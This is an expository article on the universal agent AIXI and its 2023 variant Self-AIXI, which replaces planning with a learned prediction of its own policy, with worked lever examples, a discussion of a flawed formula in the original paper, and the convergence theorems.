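# Self-AIXI: universal agents that predict their own policy instead of planning

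## AIXI and the planning it requires (2000 to 2022)

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it does not know beforehand. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, with sequential decision theory, which describes how to find the best course of action when the odds are known. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard of comparison and as a starting point for agents that computers can run. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) defined a variant, Self-AIXI, which learns about the world as AIXI does but replaces the planning with a learned prediction of its own behaviour. Judging this change requires knowing which parts of AIXI are learning, which are planning, and how good the resulting agent is.

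### Histories, policies and value

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ after any history $h$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ of each percept $e$ after any history $h$ and action $a$. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability $\nu^\pi$ of every possible history. The true environment, the one the agent is in, is written $\mu$.

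Most work on reinforcement learning makes stronger assumptions. It typically treats the environment as a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the agent can ignore everything earlier. Here the whole history may matter, much of the environment may be hidden, and there may be traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. The model still simplifies by separating the agent from the environment, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The two interact only through actions and percepts, which fits a chess program but fits a robot badly, since the robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on.

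Because the future has no end, the agent has to count near rewards for more than distant ones, or the sum of rewards may be infinite. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected discounted reward from following π, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

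The action value $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together one step at a time, with $r$ the reward contained in the percept $e$:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$$

$$Q^\pi_\nu(h,a) = \sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V^\pi_\nu(hae)\big]$$

So an action is worth a small share of the immediate reward plus a large share of whatever the policy earns from the new history. The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy can reach, and it obeys the same equations with a maximum over actions in place of the average: $V^*_\nu(h)=\max_a Q^*_\nu(h,a)$. How far ahead the agent has to look depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 percent of the total weight, and Leike calls this stretch the effective horizon.

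### Learning the environment

The agent does not know μ, so it begins with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and gives each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The environment mixture ξ is the weighted average of their predictions, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after every percept:

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid ha)$$

$$w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}$$

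A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight otherwise.

For example, an agent faces a machine with one lever and considers two candidate environments. In ν₁, a pull gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise; in ν₂, the probability is 0.4. Each starts with weight ½, so ξ assigns a reward probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6. If the first pull gives a reward, the weight of ν₁ rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3, the weight of ν₂ falls to 1/3, and the probability of a reward on the next pull becomes 2/3 under ξ. If the second pull then gives nothing, the weight of ν₁ falls to (2/3 × 0.2) / (1/3) = 0.4. The agent keeps predicting with the weighted average throughout, without ever choosing one candidate.

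For AIXI, Hutter made the class about as large as is useful. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, and also those whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. AIXI uses Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which gives each environment ν a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 100-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 110 bits. Every environment in the class, however contrived, has a positive weight. Because the class is so large, the assumption that it contains μ is weak. Leike notes that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that nothing suggests the physical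 universe is not.

No program can compute the mixture over such a class. Leike proves this with an adversarial sequence that he credits to Shane Legg. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's predictions for a string of bits. A second program could call the first and always output the bit that the mixture considers no more likely than the alternative. The second program is itself one of the computable sources in the class, so the mixture would have to learn to predict its output with growing confidence. But by construction, the mixture never gives the next bit more than an even chance. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. A computer can still approximate the mixture's probability for a sequence from below by running more candidate programs for longer, but there is no way to tell how far the estimate is from the true value.

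### Choosing an action

AIXI is the agent that acts optimally with respect to this universal mixture:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h)=\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)$$

The definition is compact because $Q^*_\xi$ hides a great deal of work. Written out as far as a horizon $m$, the choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

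This calculation, called expectimax, alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts until it reaches the horizon. (For an infinite horizon, one takes the limit as $m$ grows.) The alternation matters because the agent will have seen $e_t$ by the time it chooses $a_{t+1}$, so its later actions can depend on earlier percepts.

They may also depend on what the agent learns in between. For example, the machine above could have a second lever that always pays 0.62, with the agent planning two pulls without discounting, starting from even weights. For a single pull, the safe lever is better because the uncertain lever's expected reward is only 0.6. Two safe pulls bring 1.24. If the agent tries the uncertain lever first, it pays with probability 0.6, which raises the estimated chance of another reward to 2/3, so the agent should pull it again. With probability 0.4 it pays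 nothing, the estimate falls to 0.5, and the agent should switch to the safe lever. The expected total is 0.6 + 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 1.248, slightly more than two safe pulls bring. The agent therefore tries the uncertain lever first without a separate rule for exploration. The expectimax sum already includes the value of what the agent learns, because ξ updates its weights along every imagined branch.

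AIXI learns a model of its environment but not a policy. Its posterior weights $w(\nu\mid h)$ carry over from step to step and summarize all the evidence so far. At each step, AIXI computes its action from scratch by expanding the tree of possible futures, which grows exponentially with the horizon, and then discards the tree. Catt and colleagues therefore class AIXI as a pure planner with respect to its policy, and they regard the discarded computation as waste.

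With discounting of this kind, Leike observes, arriving at a history does not change what AIXI had already planned to do there. In principle, then, each new search wastefully repeats part of the previous one and reaches the same answer. AIXI's policy is a fixed function of the history from the beginning, and the agent recomputes it at each step only because the design does not store it.

### Where the mixture predicts well

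The mixture earns its place through a property called dominance. Since ξ is a weighted sum that includes μ, it gives every event $A$ at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, whatever policy the agent follows:

$$\xi^\pi(A)\;\ge\;w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(A)$$

Under the simplicity prior, that fraction is on the order of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which may be tiny but does not shrink with time. The mixture therefore assigns positive probability to everything that can actually happen.

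To say how close two sets of predictions are, the theory uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$D(P,Q\mid h)=\sup_A\,\big|P(A\mid h)-Q(A\mid h)\big|$$

This is a demanding measure when the events may concern the entire future. For a single pull of the uncertain lever, ν₁ and ν₂ are 0.4 apart. Over endless pulls they are a full 1 apart, since the event "the lever pays more than 60 percent of the time in the long run" is certain under ν₁ and impossible under ν₂. Its use here is that it bounds differences in value. For any two policies and any two environments,

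$$\big|V^{\pi_1}_{\nu_1}(h)-V^{\pi_2}_{\nu_2}(h)\big|\;\le\;D(\nu_1^{\pi_1},\nu_2^{\pi_2}\mid h)$$

The bound holds because a value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, and two distributions that assign nearly the same probability to every event must give nearly the same expectation. The bound allows for differences in policies as well as in environments, so it also applies to errors an agent makes about its own behaviour.

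In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem that connects dominance to learning, known as merging of opinions. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the learner's. If every event with positive probability under $P$ also has positive probability under $Q$, then the total variation distance between their predictions, given the history so far, goes to zero with $P$-probability one. Dominance supplies the premise. So for any policy π, the predictions of $\xi^\pi$ merge with those of $\mu^\pi$, and by the bound on values

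$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with }\mu^\pi\text{-probability one.}$$

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. For Solomonoff's mixture on a deterministic computable sequence, Leike reports that the total number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence, but that the mixture's confidence in the next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

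The more serious restriction, indicated by the superscript, is that the guarantee holds only along histories that π and μ produce. It covers on-policy value, the value of continuing with the policy the agent already follows, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

A different pair of levers illustrates the gap. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and the agent is certain of this. It considers two candidate models of the right lever. In the first, with weight 1/4, a single pull brings a reward of 1 on that step and every later step. In the second, with weight 3/4, a single pull brings 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. Pulling right has an expected reward of 0.25 per step, so AIXI pulls left. Both candidates predict the 0.5 it receives, so the weights never change and it keeps pulling left. If the first candidate is true, the agent reasons correctly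 from its prior and predicts its own rewards perfectly, but receives half the reward it could.

### Two senses in which AIXI is optimal

Two results make AIXI the usual benchmark. One concerns a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a number by averaging a policy's value over all candidate environments, each with its prior weight:

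$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi$$

where the values are those at the start, before any history. AIXI scores higher than or as high as every other policy. This is less of a discovery than it sounds. The average is the very quantity AIXI maximises, so the result amounts to a restatement of the definition, provided that the test and the agent use the same weights.

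*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) examines when the Bayes-optimal policy ends up doing as well as an agent that knew the true environment μ from the start. This self-optimizing property means that the policy's value approaches the optimal value in μ. It clearly requires a sequence of policies whose value approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class, and Hutter proved that this condition is also sufficient.

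The proof compares policies by their shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over the candidate environments with their posterior weights. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average shortfall cannot exceed that of the successful policies, which goes to zero. No individual shortfall is negative, so the shortfall in μ is at most the average divided by the posterior weight of μ. With probability one that weight stays above some positive number, so the shortfall in μ also goes to zero.

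The theorem's value depends on which classes satisfy its condition. Hutter showed that ergodic Markov decision processes do. In these, some policy visits every state again and again, so the agent can recover from any mistake. But with discounted rewards, Hutter's proof also needs the effective horizon to grow without limit, so the agent must become more patient as it ages. This happens when the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, but not with a constant discount factor γ. Catt and colleagues use a constant γ, and they grant that there may not yet be any widely recognised class that meets the condition in that setting.

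The class of all computable environments does not meet this condition either, because it includes environments with traps. In the lever example, after a history of only left pulls, a policy that is nearly optimal in the generous environment must soon pull right, but pulling right is ruinous in the other environment.

### How much depends on the prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem in the lever example is general and not specific to its two weights. It persists even when the prior gives positive weight to every environment in the universal class.

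Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. They define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do, and that gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Then they form a new mixture that puts nearly all its weight on this environment and about ε on the old ξ. The result is still a universal mixture. With ε = 0.01, any deviation from π is worth less than 0.01, because the punishing environment contributes nothing and the rest of the mixture has less than a hundredth of the weight. As long as the expected reward from following π is above 0.01, AIXI's unique best action is the one π would take. Experience cannot correct the prior, because the punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions along the histories that π produces, so their relative weights never change.

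Leike and Hutter give a case where this is plainly absurd. Let the task be to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior settles for an average reward of 1/3. Random guessing would earn 1/2. (If the agent cares only about the very next reward the problem disappears, because no threat about the future can then affect it.)

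Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents that count rewards over only a finite number of steps. Scrambling the actions before they reach the environment gives a universal mixture under which every policy is equally good, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence is relative to the universal Turing machine that defines program length. When scored by the original ξ, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest intelligence that any policy has. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal mixture under which it is almost maximally intelligent.

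Solomonoff prediction does not have this problem, because changing the machine alters the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant, and a passive predictor sees the same data whatever it believes. An agent, however, chooses which data it sees, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence against that prior.

How much weight to give this is partly a matter of taste. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The obvious test is whether the suspect machine and an ordinary reference machine can imitate each other with short programs, and this does not clearly exclude the suspect machines. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction takes more bits, mainly for a program that computes π, but that program may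 also be short. The test also assumes that the reference machine is trustworthy, although which machines to trust is the question it was meant to settle.

One response is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike proved that Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts optimally for it over an effective horizon, converges in mean to the optimal value in every environment of a countable class. Laurent Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI does not achieve this in all computable environments. Extra exploration can delay reward, though. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) compared such agents on a ten-by-ten grid with a single source of reward. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the source before step 50, while the approximation of AIXI started collecting reward much sooner. In environments with traps, an agent that is bound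 to try everything will eventually do something it cannot undo. Catt and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping AIXI as their target even though it fails stricter standards of long-run optimality, since agents that meet those standards are certain to die.

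## The 2023 construction: choosing actions with a learned model of oneself

AIXI searches from scratch at every step, but DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use the results of earlier searches to improve later ones. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves for any position in chess, shogi or Go. Before each move, the program searches ahead from these suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network alone would have picked. Training then adjusts the network to predict the result of the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves. MuZero does the same using a learned model of the game, whereas AlphaZero must be given the rules.

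Catt and colleagues describe this as an agent learning to predict its own improvements. The approach clearly works, but its justification was heuristic, and no theory established when it leads to optimal behaviour. They therefore wanted an ideal agent that relies on self-prediction as heavily as AIXI relies on search. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, present Self-AIXI as the extreme case of the approach because it drops search altogether, whereas practical programs use a learned policy to narrow the search. They add that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning too, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

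### The self-model

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's environment mixture ξ and adds a second mixture of the same form. The agent starts with a class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate policies and gives each a positive prior weight $\omega(\pi)$. The policy mixture ζ is the weighted average of their predictions about the agent's next action, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after every action the agent takes:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

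$$\omega(\pi\mid hae)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Suppose one candidate policy pulls the left of two levers with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and each has weight 0.5. Then ζ assigns probability 0.6 to a left pull. If the agent pulls left, the first candidate's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75.

A candidate policy gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, regardless of how much reward it would earn. A high-reward policy that the agent never follows loses its weight, and an agent that kept choosing badly would learn an accurate model of its bad choices. Reward affects ζ only through the actions the agent selects.

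Percepts change only the weights of environments and actions change only the weights of policies, though a percept also joins the history and so can change what each policy predicts next. The joint weight of an environment and a policy is always the product $w(\nu\mid h)\,\omega(\pi\mid h)$. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a Self-AIXI agent therefore has a self-model but does not treat itself as part of its environment, and it learns nothing about the world from its own actions. An agent with a single mixture over actions and percepts can lack this separation. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks the two separate models make little sense as an account of an agent embedded in its world, and reads Self-AIXI as a theoretical model of policy distillation, in which a program trains a policy that needs little compute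 to imitate one that needs much more.

A policy here is a function of the whole history, so a fixed policy can describe an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. For example, "pull each of the two levers ten times, then stay with the one that gave more reward" is a single policy, even though the behaviour changes at the twenty-first pull. Likewise, a single policy produces everything a learning agent does, including its early mistakes, and ζ can in principle have that policy among its candidates. Catt and colleagues left open the harder problem of whether a useful class $\mathcal{P}$ can contain the Self-AIXI policy.

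### Choosing an action with it

With both mixtures in hand, the agent can ask what an action is worth if ζ picks all the later ones. The answer is $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$, the action value of ζ in ξ, which comes from the Bellman equations with ζ as the policy and ξ as the environment. Self-AIXI takes the action for which this value is highest:

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

Written out to a horizon $m$, in the manner of AIXI's expectimax formula, the choice at step $t$ is

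$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\sum_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\sum_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\prod_{k=t+1}^{m}\zeta(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

Self-AIXI keeps only the first maximum in AIXI's formula. At every later step, it replaces the maximum with an average over actions, weighted by their probabilities under ζ. The second product starts at $t+1$ because the agent chooses $a_t$ and predicts everything after it.

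Self-AIXI predicts its later actions, much as it predicts percepts, instead of optimizing over them. This differs from planning with a horizon of one, which would compare only immediate rewards, because $Q^\zeta_\xi$ counts rewards arbitrarily far into the future.

Catt and colleagues therefore list Self-AIXI as an agent that learns but does not plan, whereas MuZero does both. That is fair if planning means searching for the best future actions, but Self-AIXI still has to work out the consequences of each action. Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that it does this by simulating its model of itself interacting with its model of the environment. They class Self-AIXI as model-based for that reason, and define another agent that also drops the environment model and predicts its future rewards directly.

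### The cycle at work

At each step, Self-AIXI computes $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$ for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. It then updates the weights in ζ on that action. The environment returns a percept, and the agent updates the weights in ξ on that percept.

On the machine with two levers, AIXI planned two pulls and tried the uncertain lever (which pays with probability 0.8 or 0.4, equally likely at first) before the safe one (0.62 every time). Suppose Self-AIXI plays this two-pull game repeatedly, on a new machine each time, and counts only the current game's rewards, without discounting. Its self-model has two candidate policies, each with weight ½. Both choose either lever with equal probability on the first pull. On the second, a responsive policy takes whichever lever then has the higher expected reward, and a random policy chooses the same way as before.

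Let $p$ be the probability under ζ that the second pull goes to the better lever. After an uncertain first pull, the second is worth 0.648 on average if the agent always picks the better lever and 0.572 if it always picks the worse. After a safe first pull the corresponding figures are 0.62 and 0.6. So

$$Q(\text{uncertain})=0.6+0.648\,p+0.572\,(1-p)$$

$$Q(\text{safe})=0.62+0.62\,p+0.6\,(1-p)$$

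The uncertain lever is the better choice only if $p$ is above 6/7, or about 0.857. Trying it is useful because of the information it provides, so an agent that expects to ignore that information gains little from trying the lever.

| Game | Weight of responsive policy | $p$ | Uncertain lever first | Safe lever first | First pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.229 | 1.235 | safe |
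| 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1.235 | 1.237 | safe |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 1.240 | 1.238 | uncertain |

In the first game $p$ is 0.75, and the agent starts with the safe lever. On the second pull it has no later pulls to predict, so it takes the lever with the higher expected reward, which is again the safe one. The responsive policy gave this pull probability 1 and the random policy gave it ½, so the odds in favour of the responsive policy double. They double again in the second game. By the third game, $p$ has passed the threshold and the agent makes the same first pull as AIXI.

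In the third game, both candidates gave the first pull probability ½, so their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the uncertain lever gives a reward. The expected reward of pulling it again then rises to 2/3, as it did for AIXI, and the agent pulls it again. The self-model gave this second pull probability 0.9, so the weight of the responsive policy rises to 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889. The last reward then updates ξ again.

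Between the first game and the third, the agent learned something about itself. The machines had not changed, and it began each game equally ignorant of the new lever. But it could learn only what its candidates can express. Both treat the first pull as random, so ζ will keep assigning even odds to that pull, no matter how many games the agent opens in the same way.

### Predicting one's own improvements

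Behind the example is an inequality. The highest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, so

$$\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a\zeta(a\mid h)\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)=V^\zeta_\xi(h)$$

By the agent's own estimate, taking the maximizing action once and then following the predicted policy ζ is worth at least as much as following ζ from the start. The same holds at every later history. Chaining these inequalities gives $V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\ge V^\zeta_\xi(h)$ at every history, so under ξ the agent's actual policy $\pi_S$ is never worse than the predicted one.

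The actions that ζ learns from are therefore somewhat better than those it predicted. As it learns, its predictions improve, the values computed from it rise towards what the agent can achieve, and the agent's next maximization starts from a better baseline. Catt and colleagues describe this as the agent predicting its own small improvements. They argue that if $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of all computable policies, the mixture can represent the whole process of evaluating and improving a policy. It could then predict improvements the agent has not yet made, in situations the agent has not yet met. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents use a similar rule, call this being aware of one's own learning. The value under a good self-model includes the agent's future improvement, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the value of the current policy is the reward the agent would get if it stopped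 improving now.

Meulemans and colleagues also explain intuitively why such a shallow search might be enough. Take an agent that searches $k$ steps ahead and relies on its self-model for everything beyond. At first the self-model does not account for the search. Once it has learned to predict the $k$-step choices, the values at the end of the search already reflect $k$ steps of planning, so the search and the self-model together cover $2k$ steps. The self-model can then learn to predict these better choices, which extends the planning further. Self-AIXI is the case $k=1$. The first stage of this process occurred in the lever games, where the self-model learned the second pull and that changed the first. The argument depends on how well the self-model generalizes, since the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to new ones. Catt and colleagues needed further assumptions to prove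 that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

The scheme resembles policy iteration, a standard method for solving a Markov decision process with known rules. Policy iteration first computes the value of some initial policy in every state. It then builds a new policy that, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under the old policy, and repeats both steps. No round makes the policy worse in any state, and if there are finitely many states and actions, the method reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

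Kim and Lee describe their own relative of Self-AIXI as evaluating a policy at every step, treating the whole history as the work of a single policy, and improving that policy by choosing the next action. The description also fits Self-AIXI, but Self-AIXI differs from textbook policy iteration in two ways. Policy iteration improves the action in every state before it evaluates again, whereas Self-AIXI improves only the action at its current history, which never recurs. Policy iteration also replaces the old policy with the new one directly, whereas Self-AIXI has to infer the new policy from samples of its own behaviour, so an improvement spreads to other histories only as far as ζ generalizes. The textbook guarantee therefore does not transfer automatically, but Kim and Lee proved long-run near-optimality for a version that sometimes acts at random, provided that the candidate classes contain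 the truth.

Catt and colleagues themselves compare the agent to TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning. An agent of this kind stores an estimated value $\hat V(s)$ for each state $s$. After moving to a state $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$, it shifts the old estimate a little towards what the new information implies, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\hat V(s)\leftarrow\hat V(s)+\alpha\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)\big]$$

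TD(0) updates its value estimates using one observed reward and its current estimate of the rewards that follow. Self-AIXI also looks one step ahead, relies on its current estimate of what follows, and acts on the result. But TD(0) learns values by making small corrections to stored numbers, whereas Self-AIXI learns to predict percepts and actions by exact Bayesian updating and derives values from those predictions when it needs them. It therefore stores no values and has no step size. If it learns that a lever no longer gives reward, every value that depends on the lever changes at once, while TD(0) has to propagate the change from state to state.

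### The mistake in equation (3)

The 2023 paper gives a further formula for $Q^\zeta_\xi$, as its equation (3), and the formula is wrong. It expresses the action value of the mixture as an average over the candidates:

$$\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$$

The environment weights in this are fine. Before the percept arrives, the agent has no new evidence about the environment, because actions carry none. But an action is evidence about the policy. By the time ζ has to predict the action after $a$, it has already updated on $a$, so the value of taking $a$ and then following ζ has to use the updated weights:

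$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$$

The difference can change which action an agent chooses. Suppose an agent in a known environment chooses L or R in each of two rounds, without discounting. In the first round, L gives a reward of 0 and R gives 0.4. In the second, repeating L gives 1, repeating R gives 0.4, and switching gives 0. The candidate policies are "always L" and "always R", with weight ½ each.

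Under the corrected formula, taking L rules out "always R", so the agent forecasts a second L and Q(L) = 0 + 1 = 1. Likewise, Q(R) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the agent takes L. Under equation (3), the weights stay at ½ whichever action the agent considers. It therefore expects to repeat or switch with equal probability after L, which gives Q(L) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. After R, it expects 0.4 followed by either 0.4 or nothing, so Q(R) = 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6, and it takes R.

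An agent that followed ζ would be an "always L" agent half the time and an "always R" agent the other half, and would earn (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9 on average. The agent that uses equation (3) takes R twice and earns only 0.8. The inequality above rules out such a loss when the action values are correct. The values in equation (3) also violate the Bellman equation, since their average is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55, but the value of following ζ is 0.9.

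Wyeth and colleagues identified the error and concluded that equation (3) was probably not the intended definition, because it conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper. Their definition of Self-AIXI uses the long sum over future actions and percepts, where the update happens automatically because each factor $\zeta(a_k\mid h_{<k})$ conditions on a history that already includes $a_t$.

Wyeth and colleagues also remark that equation (3) would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, where the corrected agent is an evidential one. These are the two main schools in the philosophy of rational choice, and they disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the disagreement in terms of a hidden state $s$, some fact that the agent cannot observe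 and its action does not cause. With $P$ for the agent's model, the two schools predict the next percept as

$$\text{evidential:}\quad\sum_s P(s\mid ha)\,P(e\mid s,ha)$$

$$\text{causal:}\quad\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(e\mid s,ha)$$

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent has the chance to pet a kitten, which it would enjoy. The evidential agent refrains because petting would be a sign of infection, while the causal agent pets the kitten because petting doesn't cause infection. Everitt and colleagues think the causal agent is right here, but they think the evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second, smaller prize alone. Evidential agents leave the smaller prize and collect the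 million.

For Self-AIXI, the hidden state is which candidate policy describes the agent. It bears on later actions, whereas Everitt and colleagues' formulas concern the next percept, which is presumably why Wyeth and colleagues say "a kind of". Everitt and colleagues find that each school fails somewhere, so the label alone does not determine which weights are right. Here the right weights follow from the definition of ζ, which updates on actions. When an agent using equation (3) values L, it predicts that it might well switch afterwards, but it abandons that prediction as soon as it has taken L. The two versions agree when every candidate gives the action the same probability, as with the first pull in the lever games, or when a single candidate holds all the weight.

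The corrected formula divides by $\zeta(a\mid h)$, so the agent cannot compute what would follow from an action to which ζ gives probability zero. For the same reason, Everitt and colleagues require an agent's model to give every action some probability. Adding a uniformly random policy to $\mathcal{P}$ is enough to meet this condition, but it can make the agent misjudge some actions. Suppose the random policy has a weight of 1 percent and all the other candidates rule out some action. Taking that action would move the entire weight to the random policy. The agent therefore values the action as if it would behave at random from then on, even when it would in fact keep choosing carefully.

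## The 2023 convergence theorems and what they assume

By ξ's estimate, Self-AIXI always does at least as well as its self-model predicts, but the predicted behaviour may be poor. Catt and colleagues therefore set out to prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's as the history grows. Their main results, Theorems 16, 18, 21 and 22, rest on assumptions of very different strength, and much of the argument depends on one assumption about untried actions.

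### What the theorems state

Theorem 16 compares the value of Self-AIXI with the optimal value, computing both under ξ. The histories are those that arise when Self-AIXI acts and ξ supplies the percepts, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi$ is the average over them:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big]\to 0$$

AIXI attains $V^*_\xi$ by definition, so the difference in brackets is the expected gain, under ξ, from switching from Self-AIXI to AIXI at step $t$.

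Theorem 18, which Catt and colleagues call their main theorem, keeps the same two values but takes the histories from the true environment. For every μ in $\mathcal{M}$,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big]\to 0$$

Since the value under ξ is also the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, Catt and colleagues restate this theorem as convergence to maximal intelligence. The restatement uses posterior weights on late histories. Self-AIXI can score below AIXI when measured from the beginning, because its early mistakes then count. In the first two lever games, for instance, it opened with the safe lever, which AIXI would not have done.

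Theorem 21 concerns the rewards that the two agents would really get. It compares their values in μ, again on the histories that Self-AIXI produces there:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[\,|V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\mu(h_{<t})|\,\big]\to 0$$

This theorem still uses AIXI as the standard, so it guarantees good performance only if AIXI itself performs well. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can ruin AIXI's performance.

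Theorem 22 drops AIXI as the standard and uses the best value that any policy could reach in μ. If some policy π produces the histories, then under conditions on the environment class and the self-model

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with }\mu^\pi\text{-probability one.}$$

The case of most interest is π = π_S, where the agent made the history itself.

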